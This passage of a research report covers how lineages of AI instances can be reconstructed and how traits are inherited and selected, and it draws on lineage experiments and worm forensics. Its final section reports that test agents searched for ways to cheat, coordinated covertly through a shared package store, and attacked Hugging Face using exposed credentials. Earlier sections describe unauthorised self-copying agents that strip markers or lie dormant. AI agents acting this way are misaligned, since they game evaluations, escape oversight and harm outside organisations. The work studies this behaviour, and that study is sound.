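1. Run about twenty separate families of thirty instances each on an isolated network. Let some parents make exact copies and others edit their files, and give some children two memories.
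2. Have the launcher record every true parent, then hide the log and remove any names or file dates that would give away the order by accident.
3. Delete a set share of the instances, such as none, a quarter or half. Choose them at random in some families and wipe whole machines in others.
4. Mix the survivors from several families and add unrelated instances that use the same public template.
5. Give the files to a team that doesn't know the answers. For each instance, the team must give a probability for every possible parent, including an unseen one, and for every possible founder.
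6. Open the log only after the team has submitted its answers.
7. Repeat the reconstruction without the markers, then without the network logs, to measure what each adds.

The laboratory should report three results separately. The first is the share of instances assigned the correct parent, counting "unseen" as correct if the parent was among those deleted. The second is the share traced to the correct founder. Measuring this requires several families, because with only one, a team could score 100% by always naming the oldest instance. The founder score should be separate because a tree can have the right shape and the wrong root, as Yax and colleagues found with models.

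The third is *calibration*, which measures whether the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a team gives 40 parents a probability of about 0.9, about 36 should be correct. If only 28 are, the method is overconfident, perhaps because it counted linked clues twice. A team can be well calibrated even when exact copies make it impossible to identify the parent, for example by giving each of four indistinguishable candidates a probability of 0.25.

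A method can be good at telling true parents from unrelated models and still pick the wrong parent. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested ways to find the parents of 22 language models from their answers to multiple-choice questions. One version separated true parents from models of other families almost perfectly but ranked the true parent first in only 19 cases. Their final version got all 22. They calculated error margins by resampling whole models because the 411 pairs they compared weren't independent. A test of AI families should resample whole families, since one mistake near a founder can misplace an entire branch.

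### The nearest published tests

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for language-model agents. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that covers the full chain of evidence, even within a single run. They found these works by following citations from fifteen chosen ones, so they may have missed some. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents family trees from a population of language-model agents, but these show the ancestry of artifacts the agents made, and another AI inferred the links.

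The closest test uses models. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, grew 25 trees of seven or nine language models and then reconstructed them without looking at the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. Between a parent and its child, the probability should therefore rise for one task and stay about the same for the others. A grandparent differs from the child on two tasks, while a sibling shows a rise on one and a fall on another. The researchers scored each possible parent as

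score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

and selected the tree with the highest total.

| | Using the training examples | Using other examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct parent | 74% | 56% |
| Correct generation | 71% | 62% |
| Correct parent if every model is called the founder's child | 32% | 32% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Without the training examples, the method found only 23% of parents in trees that began with an 8-billion-weight model, which is worse than calling every model the founder's child. The main results also depend on the assumptions that the investigator knows the founder and all the fine-tuning tasks, that no model is missing and that none has two parents. An investigation of AI instances would seldom meet these conditions.

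Biologists have run tests closer to the one proposed here. *Crowd-sourced benchmarking of single-sample tumor subclonal reconstruction* describes a challenge in which teams received DNA data from 51 simulated tumours but not the tumours' histories. In another challenge, in 2021, teams tried to reconstruct the family trees of cells. *Maximum likelihood inference of time-scaled cell lineage trees with mixed-type missing data* reports that every method had an error of at least 0.55 on a set of real cells, where 0 is a perfect tree. Each cell's record had only ten sites and so held very little information. A blind test on AI instances could reveal a similar shortage of information before anyone relied on the method in an investigation.

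### Which errors matter

A mistake in a tree can ruin one use of it and leave another unaffected. Suppose the evidence gives D's parent as B with probability 0.50, E with 0.45 and F with 0.05, and it is certain that B started E. B and E are almost equally likely to be the parent, but D belongs to B's branch in both cases, so the probability that it belongs there is 0.95. A is the founder whichever of the three is the parent. That is enough for an investigator looking for the founder, but a researcher measuring heritability needs to know the parent, because comparing D with the wrong one distorts the estimate.

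| Error | Measuring inheritance and selection | Finding the founder | Removing every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parent in the right branch | Compares the child with the wrong instance | Usually harmless | Usually harmless |
| Parent and child reversed | Gives both the wrong number of children | Serious if one is the founder | Usually harmless |
| Two families joined | Adds a false link | May implicate the wrong person | May misdirect the search |
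| Childless instance missed | Distorts measures of selection | Usually harmless | Leaves a copy running |
| Probabilities too high | Makes results look too precise | May lead to a false accusation | May end the search too early |

A researcher can run the analysis on many trees instead of settling on one parent for D. The trees are drawn in proportion to their probability, so B is the parent in about half of them and E in most of the rest. If the heritability estimate varies widely between these trees, the uncertainty about parents is too large for a firm result.

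## Measuring whether traits are inherited and selected

A family of AI instances evolves by natural selection if its members vary in some trait, children tend to resemble their parents in it, and the trait affects how many descendants an instance leaves. A researcher can measure the variation by testing every instance, but measuring inheritance and reproduction also requires a lineage tree, which shows which parent to compare with each child and how many children each instance had.

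Any of these conditions can be missing. Exact copies have no inherited differences. Cautious instances may leave more copies than bold ones, but if their caution arose only by chance, the next generation will be no more cautious than the last. A trait can also pass faithfully from parent to copy for many generations without affecting how many copies an instance leaves.

### The slope of child on parent

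Suppose a laboratory gives every instance the same test and scores its caution from 0 to 100. An instance's score can be written as

*z* = *g* + *e*

where *g* is the part that comes from what the instance can pass on, such as its prompt, and *e* is everything else, including random sampling during the test. A child that receives *g* unchanged scores *z*′ = *g* + *e*′. If *e* and *e*′ are unrelated to each other and to *g*, the scores of parents and children vary together only through *g*, so Cov(*z*, *z*′) = Var(*g*). The slope of the line that best predicts the child's score from the parent's is then

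*b* = Cov(*z*, *z*′) / Var(*z*) = Var(*g*) / Var(*z*)

This slope is the trait's *heritability*, the share of its variation that passes from parent to child. If the slope is 0.60 and a parent scores ten points above average, its children are expected to score six points above average. Random changes to *g* during copying don't change the expected slope, as long as they don't depend on the parent's score.

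In animals with two parents, each passes on only half of its genes, so biologists double the slope for one parent. A patient usually catches a virus from a single source, and an AI instance usually has a single parent, so the slope doesn't need to be doubled in either case. *Immuno-epidemiological Modeling of HIV-1 Predicts High Heritability of the Set-Point Virus Load* uses the undoubled slope between the patient who transmitted the virus and the one who caught it.

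Heritability also depends on the test. If Var(*g*) is 60 and Var(*e*) is 40, the slope is 0.60. If all of *e* is test noise and the laboratory asks four times as many questions, Var(*e*) falls to 10 and the slope rises to 60/70, or 0.86. Heritability depends on the population too, as *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* stresses. Among exact copies, Var(*g*) is zero, so heritability is zero even though every child inherits everything its parent has.

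Small families give imprecise estimates. A slope of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.3 with 30 parent–child pairs and about ±0.1 with 200. The true margins are wider because siblings share a parent, so they add less information than pairs with different parents.

### From the slope to the next generation

Here are four invented instances from one generation, with their children.

| Instance | Caution score | Number of children | Children's scores |
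|---|---|---|---|
| J | 40 | 0 | – |
| K | 50 | 1 | 52 |
| L | 60 | 1 | 58 |
| M | 70 | 2 | 62, 66 |

The four instances average 55. Counting each parent once for every child gives (50 + 60 + 70 + 70) / 4 = 62.5. The difference of 7.5 is the *selection differential*, *S*, which measures how strongly reproduction favoured caution. The slope through the four parent–child pairs is 0.60. The *breeder's equation* predicts the change in the average from one generation to the next, *R*:

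*R* = *b* × *S* = 0.60 × 7.5 = 4.5

The children do average 59.5, though real data would rarely fit so well. If nobody had recorded J, the parents' generation would appear to average 60 and *S* would be 2.5, a third of its true value.

When heritability is low, even steady selection changes a trait slowly. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports that wild red deer females that gave birth earlier had more young, with a selection differential of −1.37 days. Heritability was only 0.17, so the breeder's equation predicted that births would move earlier by about a quarter of a day per generation.

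The *Price equation* divides the same change into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

where *w* is an instance's number of children, *w̄* is the average number, and Δ*z* is how far its children's average score differs from its own. The first term is *S*, or 7.5. The second is the average change during copying, (2 − 2 − 8 − 4) / 4 = −3, and the two add up to 4.5. This equation is exact for any data, because it describes a change that has already happened, while the breeder's equation predicts one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to training, where the "population" is a model's possible answers. It estimates the selection term from sampled answers and compares it with the measured change in a trait between saved versions of the model.

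Researchers can also rearrange the breeder's equation to estimate heritability as *R*/*S*. This estimate can be wrong if something else changed between the generations. If a harness update had made all four children three points more cautious, *R* would be 7.5 and the estimate 1.0. To avoid this problem, *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, an experiment on plants, measured *R* as the gap between the selected plants and a control population in the same generation. A control family of AI instances would have received the same update, so the three points would cancel out.

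### When the tree is wrong

If a fraction *q* of the recorded parents are really random members of the population, those pairs contribute nothing to the covariance. The estimated slope is

(1 − *q*) × *b* = 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48

for an error rate of 20%. This assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the trait and that the wrong parents have the same average and spread as the right ones. If an audit has established the error rate, the researcher can recover the true slope by dividing by 0.8.

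Recording a grandparent as a parent affects the measured slope differently depending on how the trait is passed on. If a parent writes its notes to match how it actually behaved, including chance variation, and its children follow those notes, each generation keeps 60% of its parent's deviation from average. The slope between grandparent and grandchild is then 0.60² = 0.36. But if every instance passes on its prompt unchanged and the rest of the variation is test noise, the grandparent predicts the grandchild as well as the parent does. Comparing the parent-child and grandparent-grandchild slopes in a well-recorded part of the tree shows which case applies.

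| Error in the tree | A true slope of 0.60 appears as | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of parents are random instances | 0.48 | Errors are unrelated to the trait |
| All recorded parents are grandparents | 0.36 | The child inherits its parent's actual behaviour, and the grandparent matters only through the parent |
| 20% of recorded parents are grandparents | 0.55 | The same |
| All recorded parents are grandparents | 0.60 | The prompt passes on unchanged and the rest is noise |
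| Every parent and child are swapped | 0.60 | Scores vary equally in both generations |

Ornithologists have studied this problem for decades, because the male that feeds a chick isn't always its father. In *The influence of nonrandom extra‐pair paternity on heritability estimates*, Firth, Hadfield and colleagues (2015) derive the same (1 − *q*) formula for random errors and then consider errors that depend on the trait. Suppose there are two types of male, and rivals father all the chicks that one type raises. If the rivals are always of the same type, the recorded father has the right trait and the estimate is correct. If they are always of the other type, the estimate falls to zero.

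Real bird populations are less extreme. Firth and colleagues used a family tree of great tits near Oxford in which 12.5% of the offspring had a different father from the one observed at the nest. In their simulations, recording the wrong fathers usually lowered the heritability estimate by less than 15% of its true value, and by almost 20% when males lost chicks to the rivals least like themselves. These mistakes distort the estimate more in species with less faithful pairs. *Heritability of plumage colour morph variation in a wild population*, a study of Australian magpies, says the error could reach 40% when more than a quarter of the recorded fathers are wrong.

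Swapping parent and child has little effect on the regression slope. *Parent-offspring regression to estimate the heritability of an HIV-1 trait* shows this using simulated infections in which donor and recipient were sometimes swapped. The swap does affect measurements of selection, because it credits the wrong instance with the child. The same study estimated higher heritability when it included only pairs with very similar viruses. These were more likely to be true pairs, but there were fewer of them to analyse.

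A reconstructed tree of AI instances can also bias the slope upwards. If an investigator assigns each child to the candidate parent with the most similar prompt, and the prompt affects caution, every child gets a parent that resembles it in caution, even if caution isn't inherited. A study of inheritance should therefore rely on spawn records or inherited markers, which are unrelated to the trait.

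### Same model, same task, same machine

Children can resemble their parents without inheriting anything from them. Suppose half of a population runs on a model that averages 40 on the caution test, half runs on a model that averages 60, and every child runs on its parent's model. Within each half, scores have a variance of 100 and a child's score is unrelated to its parent's. The difference between the models adds another 100 to the total variance and produces all of the covariance between parents and children, so the overall slope is 100/200, or 0.50.

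Whether this counts as inheritance depends on the question. If parents choose their children's model, the children inherit that choice and selection can act on it. But a slope of 0.50 doesn't show whether prompts or notes transmit caution. Calculating the slope separately within each model would measure that.

Shared tasks and machines can also make instances behave alike without inheritance. A parent and child that both handle payments may be careful because payments call for care, and two instances on a slow server may both give up early. *Heritability of telomere variation*, a paper on the protective ends of chromosomes, warns against simple parent–offspring regression whenever relatives share an environment, and recommends measuring parents and offspring at the same age. AI instances should likewise be tested after the same number of steps, because a parent with a week of notes isn't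 comparable to a child that has just started.

Random reassignment is a better remedy than statistical correction. Biologists call their version *cross-fostering*: they move some chicks into another pair's nest. A laboratory could start 20 children from a cautious parent and 20 from a bold one, then give half of each group the other parent's task. The average scores might be:

| | Cautious parent's task | Bold parent's task |
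|---|---|---|
| Cautious parent's notes | 70 | 58 |
| Bold parent's notes | 62 | 50 |

Without the exchange, the researcher would have seen only 70 and 50 and might have attributed the whole 20-point gap to the notes, which account for 8 points. The task accounts for the other 12. A real experiment would need many pairs of parents, since two parents may differ for many reasons.

In birds, cross-fostering tends to overestimate heritability, because chicks from one nest share more than genes. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* compared cross-fostering estimates with those from a full family tree and found signs of overestimation for two of three traits, though the differences weren't statistically significant. A laboratory can reassign AI instances before they take their first step, which removes most of this problem but not the effects the parent's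 task has already had on the notes. The HIV study found that its slope was too high for a similar reason: what a patient passed on depended partly on conditions in that patient's body. Assigning tasks to the *parents* at random would show how much of the inherited caution began as a response to a task.

### Twenty agents in a market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a population that meets all the conditions for evolution. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round, each agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

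In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token condition, wrong answers were free but each output token cost one unit. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. A new agent replaced each one, with a parent drawn at random from the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make the child's. The researchers told neither the agents nor the rewriting model how the market paid, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback.

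The researchers also ran a *neutral control*, which has copying and variation but no selection. There were no payments, and in each round they replaced two randomly chosen agents with children of randomly chosen parents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Average of ten runs | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
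| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lines left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest line | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the token condition, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more sums right, so removing the agents that used the most tokens also removed the accurate ones. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral control, so the link comes from the model and not from the market. A laboratory that measures only the trait it expects selection to favour could miss such a change.

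#### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The ten token runs ended with 200 agents, but these are far from 200 independent observations. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 agents descended from a single founder, so an accident in one early prompt could affect every one of them. The standard formula for the effective number of observations is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of agents, *m* the number per run and *r* the correlation between agents in the same run. With a correlation of 0.8, the 200 agents are worth about 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 12 observations. Treating them as 200 would make chance differences look like firm results.

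Pilgrim and colleagues therefore reduced each run to one average per round and compared ten values with ten. This is enough to detect a consistent effect. Accuracy rose in all ten runs of the accuracy condition. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all ten moving the same way would be 2 in 1,024.

#### What the neutral control can exclude

A model that rewrites prompts may push them in some direction even when nobody selects the results. In the neutral control, both accuracy and token use rose, probably because Sonnet tends to make prompts more elaborate. Accuracy rose by 29 points, about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy condition. Neither rise in the control was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with ten runs that is weak evidence against drift.

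Compared with the neutral control, the token condition ended the runs with significantly fewer correct answers and lower token use, and the accuracy condition ended with significantly more correct answers. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute these three differences to selection. They don't attribute the accuracy condition's higher token use to selection, because the neutral control ended at a similar level. This is cautious, because the neutral control had more than twice as many replacements, which gave the rewriting model more chances to elaborate.

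However, the neutral control measures the model's bias only in rewriting fairly ordinary prompts. Given a prompt that demands silence, Sonnet might tend to produce an even stricter one. In that case, selection would have started the move towards silence, and biased rewriting would have carried it further. The researchers could test this by copying prompts from the end of a token run for another 25 rounds without selection.

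The number of surviving founding lines depends on how many agents were replaced as well as on selection. The neutral control lost two thirds of its lines by chance alone, leaving 6.7. This is a fair baseline for the token condition's 1.3, because both conditions replaced about 50 agents per run. The accuracy condition replaced only 18 or 19. A rough calculation for random replacement gives about ten surviving lines after 18 replacements and six after 50. The accuracy condition's 5.1 lines should therefore be compared with about ten, which makes the effect of selection there much larger than the table suggests.

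Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, after a pilot in which they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents never traded or communicated. The experiment shows that a simple market can make prompts evolve within 25 rounds, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

### Higher scores without inheritance

Removing weak members can raise a population's average even if children inherit nothing useful. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) measured inheritance separately from this effect, child by child. They used twelve prompts for agents that negotiate over three items. To make a child, a model combined one agent's prompt with examples of a successful rival's replies. They then placed the child's behaviour on a scale where 0 matches the agent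 whose prompt it received and 1 matches the rival.

When the model rewrote the whole prompt, paraphrasing alone produced most of the child's resemblance to the rival. The child moved to 0.30 when the model was told to take nothing from the rival, and to 0.39 when the model never saw the rival. Telling the model to take 30% from the rival added only 0.10. When the model instead wrote short rules based on the rival's replies and appended them to the prompt, the child moved by 0.33, and it didn't move when there were no rules to append.

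Chong and colleagues then ran populations for 40 generations, three times with each method, and scored them against a fixed panel of founders. With full rewriting, the average rose from 0.66 to 0.738, still below the best founder's score of 0.771. A sample of the children had inherited nothing measurable from their rivals, and the researchers conclude that the rise came from eliminating weak prompts. With appended rules, the average reached 0.850 and every run beat the best founder.

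These results come from one small model playing one game, but the method should work in other studies. A laboratory can make a control child in the usual way, leaving out the parent's contribution, and count a child's resemblance to the parent as inherited only to the extent that it exceeds the control's.

### Language models that copy themselves

In both experiments, outside software chose the parents and arranged the copying. Hintze studied small language models that produce their own offspring in a sandbox that runs whatever program they write.

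1. The sandbox runs the parent's program.
2. The program builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text.
3. The sandbox prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out the program from memory.
4. The sandbox runs this output as the child's program, and the cycle starts again.

The simplest version is a program of 1,791 bytes. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each model. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. Each of the rest had an error that stopped it from reproducing. One would have saved its model as "ox.tering.model", a name the sandbox doesn't look for.

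Differences that kill their carriers can't be used to test inheritance, so Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program copies but never executes. One offspring had the error described earlier, "evs." instead of "ever". All 20 of its children inherited it, and so did all 20 children of one of them. This is stronger evidence of inheritance than a slope, because neither chance nor a shared environment could plausibly have produced such a specific change 40 times.

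#### Selection for accurate copying

For the main selection experiment, Hintze designed a founder that copied itself badly, so that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 then reproduced for 16 generations. Each member had 40 trillion computing operations for training its model and making children, and each child took one trillion. The founder used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 children.

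The share of exact copies rose to 92%. All 88 working members of the last generation had inherited the same two mutations. Each mutation fused two lines of settings; one made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. A descendant with the first mutation made 12 exact copies in 21 attempts, and one with both made 21 in 25. The family tree links the improvement to particular mutations and shows when each one spread. But Hintze describes a single population, so the result doesn't show how often selection would succeed.

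In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to train their models. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained at all took 99 of the 100 places for parents. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct by the next generation. Counting every child started could mislead a study of AI instances in the same way. It is safer to count only children that work, and better still to count only those that have children of their own.

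#### Parts that nobody selects

Hintze also added extra content to three lines of descent. One carried a table that controls a simple block-catching game, and Hintze always continued the line from a high-scoring child. The table's score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps. Another line carried 100 facts that had no effect on reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had acquired errors, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

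Unselected content like this can serve as a neutral control within the same family because it goes through the same copying as the selected part, but only if selection doesn't affect it indirectly. The third line carried a short story that no selection rule mentioned, yet the story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Shorter text takes fewer resources to copy, and Hintze was selecting for efficient copying.

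#### Which ways of copying allow evolution

Exact copies of a weight file can't evolve, but these experiments show that models trained from an inherited program can. Hintze also tried copying the weights with small random changes, in 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Scores on the same game rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes, after which their weights were copied exactly and they stopped evolving.

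Hintze tried only one method, teaching, on a standard pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B. In teaching, the child learns from text that its parent generates. After training on two billion tokens of this text, the child had about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven benchmarks. Hintze measured only one generation and expects later ones to lose more.

These results don't rule out evolution in agents that copy their weights exactly. The agents in the market experiment all shared one unchanging model, and they evolved through their prompts.

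### Two million models on Hugging Face

The largest study of inheritance among AI systems concerns models rather than running instances. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked fine-tuned models to the parent models their uploaders declared. They compared each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task.

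Members of one family were much more alike than random pairs, as expected if traits are inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child independently changes 15% of its traits, it matches its parent on 85% of them but its sibling on only about 72% (0.85²). Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same way.

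The individual traits show these shared directions. About 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence most often changed to the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. The task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and their documentation was about half as long.

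Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits cause these trends. Neither would count as selection under the Price equation, because the changes happen between parent and child. Showing selection would require finding that models with permissive licences have more descendants. Shared tools are another likely cause, since the documentation of about 30% of the derived models contains a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two developers who use the same fine-tuning software may upload nearly identical descriptions even if neither copied them from the parent model.

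The data also come from what uploaders wrote about their models, so they don't measure how the models behave. A child model can have a different licence from its parent but behave the same way, or vice versa. Testing whether behaviour is inherited would require giving the same questions to parents and children across many families, and comparing children only with others made from the same base model.

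## Tracing a family of unauthorised copies

An investigator who finds one unauthorised copy can try to trace the rest of its family in five steps.

| Step | Evidence that would settle it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve samples and network records | Hashed copies of memory, disks and logs, made before anyone cleans the machines | Clocks that disagree, or records that the agents altered |
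| Decide whether the instances are one family | Signed markers with the same founder, or shared changes found in no public release, along with connections between the machines | Two people who installed the same public agent |
| Find the earliest instance and its point of entry | An arrival that leads outside the family, such as a person's login or upload | An older instance that somebody has wiped |
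| Look for branches not yet sampled | A search of every machine that a known instance contacted, and of every ancestor named in a marker | Copies that no available search can detect |
| Test whether a removed branch is gone | Silence for long enough that a survivor would almost certainly have shown itself | Dormant copies, and leftover keys or files |

The investigator should cut a machine off from the network before copying anything, because a running instance may spread or delete its files. But the machine should stay on until someone has copied its working memory, because that may hold the only record of the instance's latest exchange with its model, along with the keys it was using. If the model runs on a company's servers, the investigator should also ask the company to keep its logs.

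For the last step, the investigator can calculate how long to wait. If a surviving copy has a 10% chance each day of contacting an address that the investigator is watching, the chance that it stays hidden for *t* days is 0.9^*t*, which is 4% after 30 days and 1% after 44. If the investigator initially put the probability of a surviving copy at 50%, 30 quiet days lower it to about 4%. The calculation fails if the copy has instructions to wait 60 days before making contact, so the investigator should look for such instructions in the copies already seized.

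### Stuxnet's record of its own path

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, built to sabotage industrial equipment. Each time it infected a computer, it added the time and some details of that computer to a record inside itself. Every copy therefore carried a list of the machines its lineage had passed through, much like an inherited marker.

In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) used these lists to trace the worm for the security company Symantec. Their 3,280 samples came from three versions of the worm and recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these led back to 10 initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. One organisation was attacked on three dates and another on two. At a third, three computers were infected on the same day, two of them 17 seconds apart, apparently from one USB stick.

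Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that the company could draw no meaningful conclusions from the lists until it had collected more samples, including some from six other security firms. Even then the lists were far from complete, since by late September 2010 about 100,000 infected computers had contacted the worm's control servers, roughly eight times the number of infections in the lists.

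The missing samples also affected the shape of the tree. Most infected computers seemed to have infected only one other, just as most signers of the email petition seemed to have recruited only one. Falliere and colleagues think the shortage of samples contributed more to this pattern than the worm's limit on its own spread, which made it delete itself from a USB stick after the third infection. The shortage also makes the versions hard to compare. The March 2010 version caused 69% of the recorded infections, perhaps because it entered through a less protected department or because more of its samples survived.

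The dates may also be unreliable, because they came from the infected computers' own clocks. The dossier appears to contain two errors. It says Symantec had gathered the samples by February 2010, which must mean 2011, since they include infections from May 2010. It also says 26 days passed between the creation of the worm's first version and its arrival at one organisation, although the two dates it lists are less than 15 days apart. Neither error affects the count of 10 initial infections.

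### Witty's predictable random numbers

The Witty worm, released in March 2004, kept no list of its victims. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, used the traffic it sent to identify likely infectors. Their main data came from a *network telescope*, a large block of unused internet addresses whose operator records everything that arrives. The telescope covered 1/256 of all addresses and recorded traffic from 12,451 infected addresses in 75 minutes.

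Witty chose its targets with a simple random-number generator, in which each number determines the next:

*X*ᵢ₊₁ = (214,013 × *X*ᵢ + 2,531,011) mod 2³²

The reconstruction had five steps.

1. Take one packet that reached the telescope. Its destination address and port number reveal the first half of three successive random numbers.
2. Try all 65,536 possible second halves for the first number. Only one produces the other two numbers correctly.
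3. Run the generator forwards and backwards from there to recover the numbers before and after that packet.
4. Find where the worm restarted the generator, which it did from time to time using the number of milliseconds since the computer was switched on. The right starting values are the ones that increase in step with real time.
5. List every packet that each infected computer sent. When a new victim appears, look for a computer that sent it a packet in the previous ten seconds.

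The worm sent about 4 million packets a second to 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each address therefore had only about a 1% chance of receiving a packet in any ten seconds, so a second possible source of an infection would rarely appear by coincidence. The timing data also showed a sharp peak of victims appearing within ten seconds of being sent a packet. But the method needs many packets from each computer. Kumar and colleagues used the same starting values to calculate how long 784 of the machines had been switched on, and left a full lineage for later work.

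Kumar and colleagues found the worm's probable launching point by noticing a computer that sent packets of a fixed size to an oddly limited set of addresses, which the worm's own code would not have done. The computer appeared near the start of the outbreak, and they concluded that it was running the attacker's launch tool. They gave its address, which belonged to a European consumer internet provider, to the police.

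#### A disputed list of targets

Kumar and colleagues also concluded that the attacker had started with a list of vulnerable machines. Of 135 infected computers at one American military site, 110 appeared within ten seconds, far too soon for random scanning to have found them. Because of this and how quickly someone had written the worm, the researchers speculated that the attacker was an insider at the company whose security products the worm exploited.

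Errata Security (2014) disputes the list, using a marker that the worm's author created by accident. Witty padded its packets to random lengths. If a computer sent a longer packet than the one that had infected it, the extra bytes came from its own memory, and its victims passed them on. The launch tool sent 647-byte packets, but the worm's own packets were at least 768 bytes long. Each computer that the tool infected directly must therefore have added at least 121 bytes from its own memory, which all its descendants inherited. A list of a hundred targets should have produced about a hundred versions of those bytes, but Errata Security found two.

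On this account, the military machines were monitoring traffic to huge ranges of addresses, and a packet sent to any of those addresses could infect them. Kumar and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it, because many of the machines started spreading the worm before any infecting packet had reached their own block of 65,536 addresses. But Errata Security says the machines were monitoring other parts of the Army's network, in which case packets sent to addresses outside that block could have infected them.

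The inherited bytes are the stronger evidence because they record descent directly, but like other markers they can be lost or forged. Short packets cut off the most recent bytes, which makes some machines look closer to the founder than they were. Errata Security calls its tree conclusive but says that ruling out forgery by the attacker would require data on the Army's monitoring equipment. If its account is right, one of the two reasons for suspecting an insider disappears.

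### Conditions that an AI family may lack

| What made the tracing possible | Worm | Why it may be missing in an AI family |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy extended an inherited record | Stuxnet | Agents can strip or forge markers, and most have none |
| Seven companies pooled thousands of samples | Stuxnet | Copies may sit on a few rented machines, with their models on someone else's server |
| All copies ran the same code, so researchers could recalculate its choices | Witty | Agents choose targets by reasoning from different prompts and notes |
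| Random scanning reached a monitored block of addresses | Witty | An agent that attacks chosen machines has no reason to contact unused addresses |

AI agents leave better evidence in one respect, because they write out much of their reasoning and message each other in words. An investigator who can get the transcripts may learn why an agent did something and where it got the idea.

### The Hugging Face incident

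In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents found that all the agents shared a store of software packages, and they began using it as a message board.

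*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored. The agents got into parts of the company's systems using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in its software. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

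OpenAI's test system started these agents; they did not copy themselves. They are therefore all siblings in the lineage tree, and the messages they exchanged don't affect its shape. But an outsider who seized a few of them could easily have mistaken them for a self-copying family, because most had the same weights, and they had similar instructions and information about each other's plans.

#### A tree of influence

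Wijk and colleagues also traced who gave work to whom. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents (30%) had received assignments that led back to one coordinator, directly or through other agents. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. In a diagram of these assignments, an arrow means that one agent passed work to another, which was already running and could refuse. The full diagram is a network rather than a tree because an agent could take work from several others.

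The agent that set up the main board was stuck on an impossible task. About ten hours later, the coordinator arrived with the same task and a larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings, and the coordinator called the first agent its predecessor. An investigator with only these notes might record the first agent as the coordinator's parent, although OpenAI's system had started both.

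Nor does following the assignments back lead to the origin of the attack, because a different agent was responsible for each stage.

| Event | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Starting all the agents | OpenAI's test system |
| Setting up the main board, July 8 | An agent with an impossible task, which later asked others for Hugging Face credentials |
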